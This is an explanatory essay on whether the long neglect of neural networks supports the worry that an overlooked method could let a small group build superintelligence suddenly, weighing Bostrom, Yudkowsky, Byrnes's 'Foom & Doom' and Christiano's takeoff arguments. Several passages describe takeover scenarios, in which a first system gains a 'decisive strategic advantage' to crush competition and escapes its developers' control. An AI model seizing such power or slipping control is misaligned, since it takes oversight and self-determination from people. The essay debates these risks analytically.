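# Neglected research approaches that later succeed, as an argument about AI risk

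## The argument, and the history it rests on

Neural networks underlie ChatGPT and almost every other strong AI system of the 2020s, but for long stretches between the 1960s and about 2010, most AI researchers thought little of them. Some writers on the risks of advanced AI treat this as a precedent. They argue that experts may be misjudging another method today, and that a small group working on it could build a very powerful system before governments or anyone else had prepared. Critics answer that AI now draws so much money and talent that outsiders have little left to find, or that one famous comeback is a poor guide to the prospects of neglected ideas, since others never succeeded.

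### From the perceptron to ImageNet

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and sends on a signal that depends on the total. A network learns to tell a cat from a dog through a training procedure, without programmers writing the rules. The procedure runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the answers improve.

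The American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the best-known early neural network, the perceptron, in the late 1950s. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, in which they proved that a perceptron with one layer of adjustable weights cannot compute certain simple functions. Liu (2024), in *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores*, dates the start of the first "winter" to about 1965, four years before the book that popular histories often blame for the collapse of neural network research. Around 1965 the group at the Stanford Research Institute switched to symbolic AI (programs that apply hand-written rules and logic, then the main approach in AI), and Bernard Widrow's group narrowed its work to single units that filter signals. Rosenblatt's group ran out of funds, and he died in 1971.

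Neural networks came back in the mid-1980s with backpropagation, which traces the error in a network's output back through its layers to work out how each weight should change. Researchers could now train networks of about four layers and ten thousand weights. Then, in Liu's account, the neural network community faded again from 1990 to 2010, this time without any public quarrel to explain it. However, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists neural networks among the methods that stirred excitement in the 1990s, so the second loss of favour was at least uneven.

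The turn came in 2012 at ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs label photographs. Programs are usually scored by top-5 error, the share of photographs for which the right label is not among a program's five best guesses. In 2010 the best team's error was 28.2%. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep (many-layered) network and beat the previous year's best by 9.4 points, compared with a typical yearly improvement of about 3 points. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) gives these figures and adds that by 2015 the best error had fallen to 3.6%, against 5.1% for a trained human.

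### Terms

The *current approach* means training large neural networks with very large amounts of data and compute. Its leading product is the *large language model* (LLM), which developers train to predict text and then usually train further by rewarding success on tasks. *Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers.

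*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Bostrom defines *superintelligence* as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

A *neglected approach* is a line of research that gets little money, few researchers or little respect compared with the field's main line. An approach can lack one of these without lacking the others. Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* (2026) quotes at length a *Financial Times* interview with the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, in which the journalist Melissa Heikkilä says neural networks were taboo and "practically a dead field" when he was a student in the 1980s. Her remark is about respect, and one commenter on the post calls it an exaggeration. Another points out that Bell Labs, then one of the most prestigious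 research laboratories in the world, soon hired LeCun to work on neural networks.

### The argument in steps

1. Most AI experts dismissed neural networks, for long stretches.
2. Neural networks later produced the strongest AI systems.
3. So expert neglect is only weak evidence that an approach will fail.
4. So a method that experts neglect today could produce powerful AI, with little warning.

People who accept this draw three conclusions. Governments, funders and safety researchers should watch the whole field, not only the *incumbents*, the large, well-funded laboratories that lead with the current approach. Money and people should go to several approaches instead of one. Everyone should expect that a small or little-known group can overtake the incumbents by using a different method, which is often called leapfrogging.

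Nobody disputes that neural networks now dominate, and the dispute over how deep the neglect went is one of degree. The trouble starts with the move from one method's comeback to expert judgement in general. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, makes the gap visible. Once it turns out that experts neglect a method, the odds that it will succeed become

odds before × P(neglect, if the method will succeed) ÷ P(neglect, if the method will fail).

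The success of neural networks shows that the probability of experts neglecting a method that will succeed is above zero. For neglect to be only "weak evidence" against a method, that probability must also not be far below the probability of their neglecting a method that will fail. Suppose, for illustration, that experts neglect 95% of the methods that will fail and 50% of those that will succeed. The ratio is then about 0.53, so neglect roughly halves a method's odds of success, which is weak evidence. If experts instead neglect only 5% of future successes, the ratio is about 0.05, and neglect cuts the odds nineteenfold. A single neglected success is consistent with both cases. Telling them apart would require counting the neglected methods that failed and the successes that were never neglected. Even in the first case, neglect lowers a method's odds of success, for example from 1 to 100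 to about 1 to 190.

Peter Norvig, later a director of research at Google, recalled in an interview that Liu quotes that he and his fellow students at Berkeley built a neural network in the early 1980s, ran it on a real problem, and gave up when it had not settled on an answer after two days. He guesses that it would have taken five seconds with today's computing power. If his experience was typical, researchers were right that networks did not work on the machines they had, and networks succeeded later because computing became cheaper. Cheaper computing may not help a method that disappoints for some other reason.

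"With little warning" is a further claim, and the precedent doesn't fit it well. Ten years passed between the ImageNet result and the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, with the progress public and every large technology company watching. If a neglected method followed that pattern, there would be years of notice after its first clear success. The blogger Scott Alexander responds in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that most of the five years between the transformer (the 2017 network design behind today's LLMs) and ChatGPT went on scaling up, which has now been done. He argues that a laboratory betting on a new method in 2030 could give it enough compute for human-brain-sized models almost at once. This is plausible, but the warning would be shorter only if the developer already owned the compute.

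### Where the argument comes from

The parts of the argument appear in AI risk writing between 2014 and 2017, scattered over three well-known texts.

Bostrom comes close to this argument in the first chapter of *Superintelligence*. He notes that chess, once thought to require the highest human intellect, could be played expertly by a surprisingly simple algorithm, and speculates that the same might be true of general reasoning or some key ability in programming. The best method of the day may be complicated, he writes, simply because "nobody has yet found the simpler alternative". He gives the example of the Earth-centred system of astronomy, which experts refined for over a thousand years before Copernicus overthrew it. In the same chapter he discusses neural networks alongside genetic algorithms, programs that breed solutions by mutation and selection, and says that he does not mean to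 elevate either above the rest of machine learning. He also reports that Go programs were improving by about one rank a year and might beat the human world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo, which relied on deep neural networks, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. Karnofsky thinks it debatable whether this should have surprised anyone, given how much money and hardware went into it.

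Bostrom's view of expert judgement both supports and weakens the argument. He notes that AI researchers have a weak record of predicting how fast their field will advance or what form the advances will take. But he also says that one of their typical errors is overrating their own favourite technique, which applies to champions of neglected methods as much as to the mainstream.

In later chapters, Bostrom writes that if human-level machine intelligence takes the world by surprise, "what was previously a small research project" might suddenly become the focus of intense effort around the world. *Superintelligence 6*, the reading-group notes on his chapter about the speed of such a transition, highlights one route to a sudden jump, in which a single last key insight arrives when much else is ready. If two projects follow different approaches and one works better, Bostrom expects that the rival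 may need many months to switch, even if it can watch the leader closely. He compares this with the races for the atomic bomb, satellites and long-range missiles, where the gap between the first country and the second ran from one month to five years. But he says the first system to reach the human level might instead come from a large project with expensive supercomputers.

Holden Karnofsky published his background post on 6 May 2016, when the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was planning to make AI risk a major priority. The post covers what advanced AI might be and when it might come, and leaves the reasons for that plan to a later post. He put the chance of "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, at 10% or more within twenty years. Part of his case was that deep learning had moved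 faster than practitioners ten years earlier would probably have expected. He thought that further work on it, and perhaps one to three more breakthroughs of similar scope, might get researchers the rest of the way. He also gave a reason to distrust the average expert that would support the neglect argument. Specialists may overlook that a problem which looks hard to them is easier for some other approach, and a survey that counts every respondent equally will give little weight to the few who work on the approach that matters. However, his evidence was the speed of deep learning after it succeeded, and he did not draw on the years when it was out of favour.

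*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is about the lack of warning before technological advances. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* lists the essay as new. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran one. From such cases Yudkowsky concludes that progress depends on "peak knowledge, not average knowledge". The few people who know most determine when an advance comes, so the difficulty everyone else feels is weak evidence of how near it is.

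The Wright brothers, outsiders with little money, resemble the small group in Yudkowsky's neglect argument. Fermi fits it less well, because by 1942 he was working inside a government programme that had gathered many of the best physicists alive. The world learned of that work late because the programme was secret. The essay also uses neural networks as an example of fast-improving tools. Yudkowsky estimated that one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole research community had been able to do with neural networks about five years earlier. A commenter who thought AGI was farther away than Yudkowsky did granted that an unseen project might already be ahead, but objected that the argument "doesn't seem probabilistic enough". Seeing no sign of a breakthrough is still some evidence that there hasn't been one.

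In these passages, the author never uses the long unpopularity of neural networks to judge the prospects of another unpopular method. More recent writers do, including the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes.

### A weak claim and a strong one

The argument has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that some approach that now gets little money, few researchers or little respect may later produce powerful AI. The strong form is that a particular approach will do so soon, and that only a few people or groups will control the result.

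The history of neural networks supports the weak claim about as well as one case can, but it does much less for the strong one. Someone in 1990 who was tired of symbolic AI had at least two active alternatives to back, neural networks and genetic algorithms, and Bostrom was still setting them side by side more than twenty years later. They could not have told from the failings of symbolic AI which alternative would win, or when. An enthusiast who took up the perceptron in 1958 had to wait over fifty years for a neural network to win the ImageNet competition. The kind of developer also changed, from the three people in Toronto who wrote the winning program of 2012 to some of the richest companies in the world, which make the systems descended from it.

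The practical conclusions depend on the two claims to different degrees. Watching the whole field makes sense on the weak claim alone, provided that watching takes few resources. Spreading research effort also requires that another million dollars does more good in a neglected approach than in the main line. Leapfrogging needs most of the strong claim, especially the part about few hands. That part can be separated from the rest. Astral Codex Ten's author gives a one-in-four chance that an advance as large as the LLM, or as deep learning itself, arrives within three to five years. He also expects that if scaling stalls, the large laboratories will spend a few confused months trying out the alternatives they "already have lying around", and then carry on where they stopped.

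## The case that an overlooked method could produce powerful AI in a small group

Byrnes, a physicist by training who researches AI safety in Boston, defends something close to the strong claim. He expects a small group with few resources to build superintelligence, with essentially no warning, using a new method that learns roughly as the brain does. His *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) revives a scenario that Yudkowsky and others discussed a decade or two ago, called "brain in a box in a basement", in which a system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months. "Foom" is slang for that jump. Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance expect LLMs to improve smoothly until they are superintelligent. He does not expect to convince sceptics and mainly wants to show that the scenario is coherent, so he argues for some steps and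 only states others.

| Claim | What Byrnes offers for it in the post |
|---|---|
| LLMs will never reach superintelligence | A belief, which he declines to argue for |
| The human cortex runs a powerful learning algorithm that nobody has discovered | An argument from neuroscience and evolution |
| The algorithm has a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", which LLMs lack | An argument for the simplicity; a belief about LLMs |
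| Training a human-level system takes about 1,000 times less compute than an LLM took in 2022 | A belief, with a pointer to another post |
| The method needs 0 to 30 person-years of work to go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence | Several arguments, though the number is a guess |
| The same step takes 0 to 2 years of calendar time | An inference from the small amounts of work and compute |

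A rival method would matter only if LLMs don't reach superintelligence first. Byrnes writes that they won't, whatever data, tools or further training developers add, though he "won't argue for" this belief there. He grants that he could be wrong and is glad that other people are planning for that case. He also sets a high standard for AGI, which must be able to write a business plan, found a company and bring it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue without any human help.

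LLMs might also discover the new method themselves. Byrnes doubts this and expects them to remain useful research tools. He adds that he isn't sure he would care, because his subject is what happens after the discovery. But whether LLMs make the discovery matters a good deal for who gets there first. If LLM agents do, the advantage goes to whoever can run the most of them, which probably means the incumbents.

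### The brain as proof that the method exists

Byrnes describes the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, as about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons, that all run more or less the same learning algorithm. He thinks the cortex starts out random and learns what it knows. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do. If one of them were correct and complete, someone could turn it into a program that sees, talks, reasons and runs companies. Existing simulations have no practical use, so Byrnes concludes that no one has found the algorithm yet.

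The argument can also be made from the whole brain, for readers who doubt that the cortex is so uniform. The instructions for building the brain have to fit in the fairly small human genome, and evolution had little time to change them after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with the same brain design went on to invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which resembles a task on the African savannah. This is why he thinks the core is simple, or at least "simple(ish)".

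He uses the same fact to explain how AGI would differ from today's AI. Byrnes thinks neither people nor AIs will need to do research and development for each new use of AGI, such as industrial design. An economist might say that people have to do that work, and someone who expects LLMs to become AGI would reply that AIs will do it. But the world's eight billion human brains share basically one design, and a person who wants to learn industrial design, or to steer an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot, just learns it. He regards the enormous computing and engineering budgets behind LLMs as workarounds for the lack of such a core.

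The brain proves that some physical learning system can reach general intelligence, but not that AI researchers have missed how. One commenter on the post cites the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who has written that machine-learning models have already "cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter adds that several network designs have matched the transformer without substantially beating it, and infers that most gains now come from scale. But people have mostly tested those designs as language models, and the designs could share a limit that the cortex does not have. The brain is therefore good evidence that AGI is possible on modest hardware, but weaker evidence that the missing piece is a whole new algorithm.

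This method is neglected in the sense that it lacks results and standing within AI, though by Byrnes's own account people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out how the brain learns. He compares the method's likely status shortly before superintelligence with that of probabilistic programming today. Probabilistic programming, a way of writing programs that reason about uncertain quantities, beats a few benchmarks and has some keen supporters, but "mostly nobody cares". The decades without success also count against an early arrival. Byrnes estimates that the new method will arrive in 5 to 25 years, but says nobody knows.

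### A thousandth of the compute

OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train its LLM GPT-4, mostly in 2022. Byrnes expects a thousandth of that, 2 × 10²² FLOP, to be enough to take a brain-like system from random weights to the level of an adult human. He guesses that a single consumer gaming chip could both train and run it, but he expects researchers to use about ten Nvidia H100 data-centre chips and finish in a couple of weeks. Ten H100s, each doing about 10¹⁵ operations per second, would do about 1.2 × 10²² operations in two weeks, which roughly matches his estimate of the compute needed.

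He does not defend the thousandfold figure in the post. He says that it rests largely on his opinions about which computations the brain performs, and refers readers to an earlier piece. He does argue that the known relationship between compute and performance holds for only one kind of algorithm. In a well-known 2020 paper on scaling, the curves for transformers and for an older network design, the LSTM, did not coincide. A new algorithm would have its own curve. This is a good reason not to rule out a method that needs much less compute based on experience with LLMs, but it gives no reason to expect one.

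Another commenter independently estimates that a person's brain uses very roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP in a lifetime. That much compute cost about $200,000 in 2025, and the commenter expects it to cost around $30,000 five years later. This is fifteen times Byrnes's figure, but a small company could still afford it. So the argument that a small group could pay for the training does not depend on the factor of a thousand.

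The argument depends on early versions of the method being reasonably efficient. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who commented on *Foom & Doom 1*, thinks they won't be. He expects that the first brain-like systems to match top human experts may use roughly a thousand times more compute than a human lifetime, and that closing this gap will take a while. On the lifetime estimate above, that is about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, fifteen times the compute used to train GPT-4. Only an organisation with very large data centres could supply that much, so the incumbents would have the first powerful version if they had noticed the method.

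Byrnes expects researchers to find the easy efficiency gains while the method still looks irrelevant. He says nobody would wait through a year-long training run when a few months of work on the code would shorten it drastically. This is plausible for experiments on small problems, but it is hard to know whether the same savings would carry over to a full-sized system before anyone has built one.

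### Why the method would look useless until late

An LLM gets most of its abilities from learning to predict text that people wrote, which Byrnes calls imitation learning. This produces impressive results early because the text already contains the products of human thought, but he thinks it can't get far beyond what people already know.

He expects a brain-like system to learn differently from an LLM. When Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she says "huh?" and tries to work out what he means, rather than repeating it in similar situations. Children who grow up without a grammatical language will create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language, whereas an LLM that had never seen grammatical text would not produce any.

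Byrnes's model for such learning is AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind that started with random moves and mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. According to Byrnes, getting a program like this to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it from there to far above any human takes very little more. An unfinished brain-like system would be like AlphaZero early in its training, poor at everything it tried. Few people would use it or fund it, since LLMs can already do a great deal. Any obstacle that kept it from superintelligence would probably also keep it from using language well or doing intellectual work that LLMs cannot do. By the time it did something to attract attention, its developers would have removed most of those obstacles.

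This is the most original part of the case. It gives a specific reason why a method might stay neglected until shortly before it succeeds. It also implies that progress in LLMs makes the problem worse, because the better they become, the more a rival method must achieve before anyone outside its small field notices.

Greenblatt disputes the comparison with Go. He looked at one training run of AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program that also learned from self-play. After 15 hours its rating was about 2400, roughly that of the thousandth-best human player. After 40 hours, with less than three times as much compute, it was about 4000, above the best human. But he thinks a single run makes the climb look too quick, and that with a system properly sized for each budget, going from skilled to strongly superhuman would take 30 to 300 times as much compute. If Byrnes is right about compute, this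 objection does little to weaken his argument. Three hundred times 2 × 10²² is 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than a third of what GPT-4 took and would cost about $4 million at the price above.

Greenblatt's other objection is harder to answer. Developers could train an immature brain-like system on human text, or combine it with an LLM, and so get something useful out of it much sooner. Byrnes replies that if someone installed a module in Alice's brain that made her repeat whatever Bob said, it would get in the way of her learning. Greenblatt answers that people do learn from the behaviour of others, whatever one calls it. Engineers need only find some way to use human data, even if the brain's own algorithm has none.

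The history of Go supports Greenblatt here. The original AlphaGo learned from human games before it improved through self-play, and it played Lee Sedol in 2016, before the versions that needed no human games. So in the example Byrnes relies on, a hybrid came first and was widely publicised.

### From "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence

Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years starts when the method first does something "impressive and proto-AGI-ish", such as helping with AI research, opening up a large new market or seeming visibly intelligent. He agrees that reaching that point from today's toy models will be hard, but he thinks little work remains after it. By his reading, the same gap takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which LLM-based systems take over AI research.

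Besides the simple core and the late appearance of useful results, Byrnes gives three other reasons. First, the human brain leaves plenty of room for improvement. Developers could give a brain-like AI more neurons, run it faster, make it more curious, or copy it and merge what the copies learn. Second, for the remaining work to take hundreds of person-years, some bottleneck would have to hold the system back from superintelligence without also preventing it from doing anything impressive. He cannot think of one and asks critics to name it. Third, neuroscientists have published something like 100,000 detailed papers on the brain. Once researchers understand the broad outline of how it works, he expects them to be able to look up any trick they are missing.

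The commenters discuss whether a simple method would also be quick to develop. Greenblatt points out that the core of a modern LLM is also simple, and that a 30-page guide could explain it, yet reaching present performance took many years of research. Another commenter suggests that the brain might depend on, say, twenty separate innovations. Evolution works through small changes, so each innovation should have been useful when it first appeared. Researchers might then need only a few of them to get something like AGI, and a long time to find the rest. A third commenter answers that people who copy a finished design may not see this gradual progress. Someone who copies a steam engine piece by piece may have a machine that does nothing until the last piece is in place, even though engineers developed the original from cruder engines that worked.

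Byrnes replies that the point about evolution doesn't undermine his claim, because earlier versions may well work but won't do anything that LLMs can't already do. The person-year figure therefore depends on how good LLMs are and on where one puts the threshold. If LLMs stall well below human level, a brain-like system could stand out much earlier, and more work would remain at that point.

The calendar estimate combines a small amount of work with short training runs. Thirty person-years spread over two years is a team of fifteen. At the low end, a single training run might pass the thresholds of both relevance and superintelligence, perhaps in the same week. The title's image of a small group in a basement depends more on the estimate of person-years than on the estimate of compute. If the project took 900 person-years, thirty times the upper end, finishing in two years would require 450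 people, and it would look like the work of a large laboratory.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains a rule of thumb that shows where Byrnes parts from others who expect a sudden jump:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort and skill that go into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. People who expect LLMs to bring the jump usually think that recalcitrance is high and rising, and that AIs doing AI research will raise optimisation power even faster. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will be low once someone has found the right method, so an ordinary small team will be enough. Self-improving AI might shorten the final stage of development, but his scenario does not need it.

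He also expects developers to release nothing before superintelligence arrives, because the early versions won't be worth selling, a team that needs few chips needs little revenue, and every engineer will have more obvious things to do than launch a product. Developers could slow down deliberately, but he thinks this would gain months at best.

Byrnes's conclusion differs from the strong claim that a few people or groups will control the result. He expects training to be so cheap that tens of thousands of actors around the world could build such a system once the method is known. The outcome would still be concentrated because of speed, since the first system to get there could have a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to crush or absorb all competition if it chose to. He allows that an AI might hand its power to some person or institution, but his central expectation is that the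 developers will have no reliable way to control what they have built.

### What Byrnes has added since

In July 2026 Byrnes added a note to the discussion of person-years in *Foom & Doom 1*. It addresses the view that LLMs owe their progress to a long series of algorithmic improvements, which would suggest that a new method needs such a series too. The note refers to his *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), posted that February. The research organisation Epoch AI had estimated that the compute needed to train an LLM to a given performance halves about every eight months. Byrnes thinks this and similar claims mix different things together. In his view, changes to the core learning algorithm, excluding the move to the transformer, made training perhaps ten times more efficient between 2018 and early 2026. He attributes much of the remaining improvement to better training data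 and the work of using each generation of chips efficiently.

As a check, he uses nanochat, a recent small model that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, a drop by a factor of about 600. He suggests this might break down into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data.

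Byrnes argues that a brain-like system would not get its abilities from a stock of training data, so it would have no counterpart to the gains from better data. It would also need little compute, which would let researchers run and test many versions quickly. The claim about data follows from his account of how such a system learns, but the claim about compute assumes the thousandfold figure, so it gives little independent support to that figure or to the takeoff estimate. He acknowledges that he has never trained an LLM, that he raised his estimate for the learning algorithm from 3–5 to 10 after readers objected, and that he does not consider this sort of analogy "terribly strong evidence either way".

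Developers now also train LLMs with reinforcement learning, rewarding a model when a program can verify that its answer is correct. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), Byrnes argues that this training shapes the model far less than imitation does. He estimates that even if it used half of all training compute, it might supply only 0.01% of the information that the model takes in. Several readers objected that a small amount of information can matter a great deal, for instance if it improves how the model reasons. Byrnes agrees that reinforcement learning makes models much better at things that companies care about.

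In the comments he returns to AlphaZero, which surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in 72-hour training runs. He says that reinforcement learning on LLMs does nothing on that scale, at least today, and only adjusts what the models learned from people. He sees their recent mathematical results the same way. He says mathematicians could understand an LLM's solution to a problem about unit distances using ideas they already had, and he compares learning it to learning a stranger's name.

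He still thinks LLMs can't do a kind of "figuring things out" that people can, "not now and not ever", and still says he is stating this opinion without defending it. He also admits that he finds it tricky to turn this into predictions. The 2025 post does make one prediction that could be publicly proven wrong, which is that no LLM will found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year by itself. But an LLM could improve a lot and have large effects without doing that.

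### Yudkowsky on prototypes and outlying methods

Byrnes explains why a method might stay obscure until late. Yudkowsky had argued earlier, in a September 2021 exchange with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, that the decisive system might come from a part of the field that few people were investing in, and that it need not follow any successful product. Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds* predicts gradual change, with the world economy doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expects this because he thinks somewhat weaker AI will be earning enormous sums before the strongest kind exists.

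Yudkowsky expects the first AGI to be a research prototype. He says the gap between a working prototype and a product on the market is large, so the best prototypes will be well ahead of anything on sale. Regulation and slow adoption widen the gap, so an observer who watched only revenue would miss the danger. In his example, the company that builds the fatal system could use the same technology to make a true self-driving car, but the world would end a few years before regulators would have approved the car.

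He also rejects the assumption that a system with nearly all the ingredients has nearly all the effect. A nuclear chain reaction dies out if each round of fission causes 0.999 times as many fissions in the next, but keeps growing if the multiple is 1.001. As Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discuss, AlphaGo contained little that was new by the standards of AI research and still broke the trend in computer Go. A prototype could therefore be nearly useless until someone adds one more piece.

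As Yudkowsky understands Christiano's view, the decisive system must be a plain example of a technology that already earns trillions of dollars. Yudkowsky thinks it could instead come from a "weird outskirt" of the same broad technology, where somebody could invest a billion dollars before anyone else had invested a hundred million. He mentions the Wright brothers' aircraft, which stood apart from most spending on transport, and the first atomic pile, which stood apart from most military research. In the years of AlphaGo, many companies were spending billions on better software, but no other team of about fifteen people with a large company's specialised chips was trying to build a similar system. He says advances often come where investment "wasn't dense enough to guarantee overlap".

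These examples are weaker evidence that a small group could build powerful AI in a basement than they first seem. A billion dollars is far more than a few enthusiasts with gaming chips could spend, and AlphaGo came from a subsidiary of Google. Yudkowsky argues that the main line of investment can miss the decisive method. That leaves open whether a small independent group or an unusual team inside a rich company would then build it, and his examples include both.

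He later conceded part of the point, saying that the first path to AGI could come from continuing a well-established approach, or even from the one everyone is rushing into. He thought this sounded less like the history of technology he knew, but added that history may pay more attention to the interesting cases. That selection effect is a problem for the whole argument from neglected methods, of which he is one of the strongest advocates.

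Christiano did not accept the idea of a "weird powerful prototype" and asked for precedents of systems that jumped straight from doing nothing to having a large impact. His main reply was the argument from crowded fields, that leading projects in a well-funded field have already made the easy gains. But he granted that a newcomer improving faster than the leaders could produce a very large win. Whether it did would depend on whether people adopted the new method while it was still slightly worse than the old one or only once it was far ahead, and he bet that they would adopt it early. Byrnes's account of imitation and AlphaZero is in effect a reason to bet the other way. If the new method is very bad at what LLMs do well until it overtakes them, there may be no stage at which it is only slightly worse and worth adopting.

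### What the history of neural networks adds

Byrnes makes very little use of the years in which AI researchers neglected neural networks. He mentions them once in a long post, in the section on timing, where he notes that deep learning was "a backwater as recently as 2012" and that LLMs went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. He is answering readers who think that 5 to 25 years is too soon, and his point is only that a field can change quickly. He answers the objection that someone would already have found a better method by citing other inventions that came later than they could have. Yudkowsky in 2021 likewise relied on the difference between humans and chimpanzees, and on particular prototypes, rather than on the field's past opinion of neural networks.

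Deep learning rose so quickly that it is risky to plan on the leading method of 2026 still leading in 2040. Byrnes thinks the next change could go faster, since it would not have to wait for huge data centres or for thousands of people to learn new skills.

The history of neural networks gives much less support to the claim that a better method exists. Neural networks were a known method that needed cheaper computing, whereas in Byrnes's case the chips are already good enough and nobody has the method. Faster chips alone cannot supply the missing idea, and the history of neural networks doesn't show how long finding it would take. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander treats the discoveries behind today's LLMs as a family tree and asks how far back AGI would have to branch off. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks because the brain is one. On that view, a brain-like method would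 be related to the current approach, and people who already work on large networks might be among those best placed to recognise it. Byrnes accepts that it would be another kind of machine learning but insists that kinds of machine learning can differ enormously in what they can do and how much compute they need.

The history of deep learning counts against Byrnes on who ends up in control, since the method soon passed from a small university team to very rich companies. His argument needs the next method to break that pattern, with a small team able to develop it into powerful AI before anyone larger can take over. He expects this because he estimates that the work will take little compute and few person-years. If either estimate is badly wrong, the history can't support his conclusion instead.

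## The case that heavily funded fields leave little for outsiders to find

Byrnes's and Yudkowsky's arguments both require a very large gain to go unnoticed until one group finds it. Christiano thinks this becomes less likely as a field attracts more money and people. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) describes two ways AGI might arrive, as a breakthrough within a small group or as a continuous acceleration spread across the economy, and defends the second. Christiano continued to defend it in his 2021 discussions with Yudkowsky and in the comments beneath them. If he is right, the comeback of neural networks is a poor guide to the present, because the field was much smaller and less well funded then.

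### Christiano's argument

A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make than the thing itself. So if many people want the thing, and the worse version is nearly as good, somebody will make that version first. Christiano applies this to AI, arguing that before anyone has a system strong enough to dominate the world, other people will have systems nearly as strong, which will already have brought nearly as much growth and military power. The group that takes the last step would then have only a modest lead.

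People who expect a sudden breakthrough often imagine a "secret sauce", a single missing insight that turns a mediocre system into an extraordinary one. Christiano replies that there are few historical cases of this in problems that many people cared about. The research group AI Impacts takes a similar view in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. It defines a discontinuity as an advance well above the earlier trend, and measures its size by the years of ordinary progress that would have produced the same improvement. The group has found no convincing argument that a large discontinuity is more likely in AI than the "extremely low base rate for all technologies" suggests, though it considers the question open.

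The other half of the argument concerns money. A technology is easier to improve when people have spent little on it, because nobody has yet tried the obvious things. Christiano doesn't expect a technology that could decide who runs the world to stay underfunded. He thinks investors will see powerful AI coming and put large sums into every relevant technology before any of them becomes decisive. In a later conversation he reduced this to two rules of thumb, that doing things generally takes a lot of work and that bigger returns generally attract more people.

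Yudkowsky objects that the world is not that competent, and cites its failure to prepare for Covid-19. But investors expect to get rich from AI, which they could not expect from preparing for a pandemic. The Covid example is better evidence about how governments will respond to warnings than about whether companies will miss a profitable method.

In the comments, Christiano gave about a 30% chance to a fast takeoff by his own economic definition, and 10–20% to something like the world Yudkowsky imagines. He also accepts that a field can be an exception if there is a specific reason. He thinks someone could have made excellent arguments in advance that nuclear weapons would bring a jump, but says he has not heard comparable arguments about AI. Byrnes tries to supply one with his account of the cortex.

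### Gains that nobody was trying for

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence that small changes can bring large gains is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Their brains are similar, but only humans build spaceships. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a few simple changes could have made their brains much better at both, even though evolution never made those changes.

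Scott Alexander illustrates the reply in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) with a company that designs better and better products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales jump overnight from almost nothing to millions of units. This can only happen to a company that has ignored an obvious source of profit for years, and AI companies are looking hard for such sources.

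Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how much this explains. Yudkowsky points out that evolution was not selecting humans for nuclear engineering either. It selected them for chipping flint and outwitting one another, and the same brains could also build reactors. Evolution adds few genes at a time, so he infers that there must be some small change to a chimpanzee-like mind that opens up a great many skills at once. Alexander came away thinking that the comparison deserves little weight, and I can see why a reader would agree that it settles less than either man hoped. It does show that such a change exists for brains. But it is not evidence about whether thousands of well-paid researchers would overlook the equivalent change in software, since evolution was not a deliberate search for one.

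Yudkowsky's other examples come from business and engineering. He asks which company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10% of Amazon's market value, and which digital currency came out a year before Bitcoin with all but one of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their successful aircraft, but the prototypes were not aircraft that flew 80% slower. These examples are evidence against the rule that a slightly worse version comes first and is nearly as useful. They are weaker evidence against the claim that heavily funded fields leave little for outsiders to find. Few people were working on digital currency before Bitcoin or on powered aircraft before 1903, so Christiano would expect surprises there.

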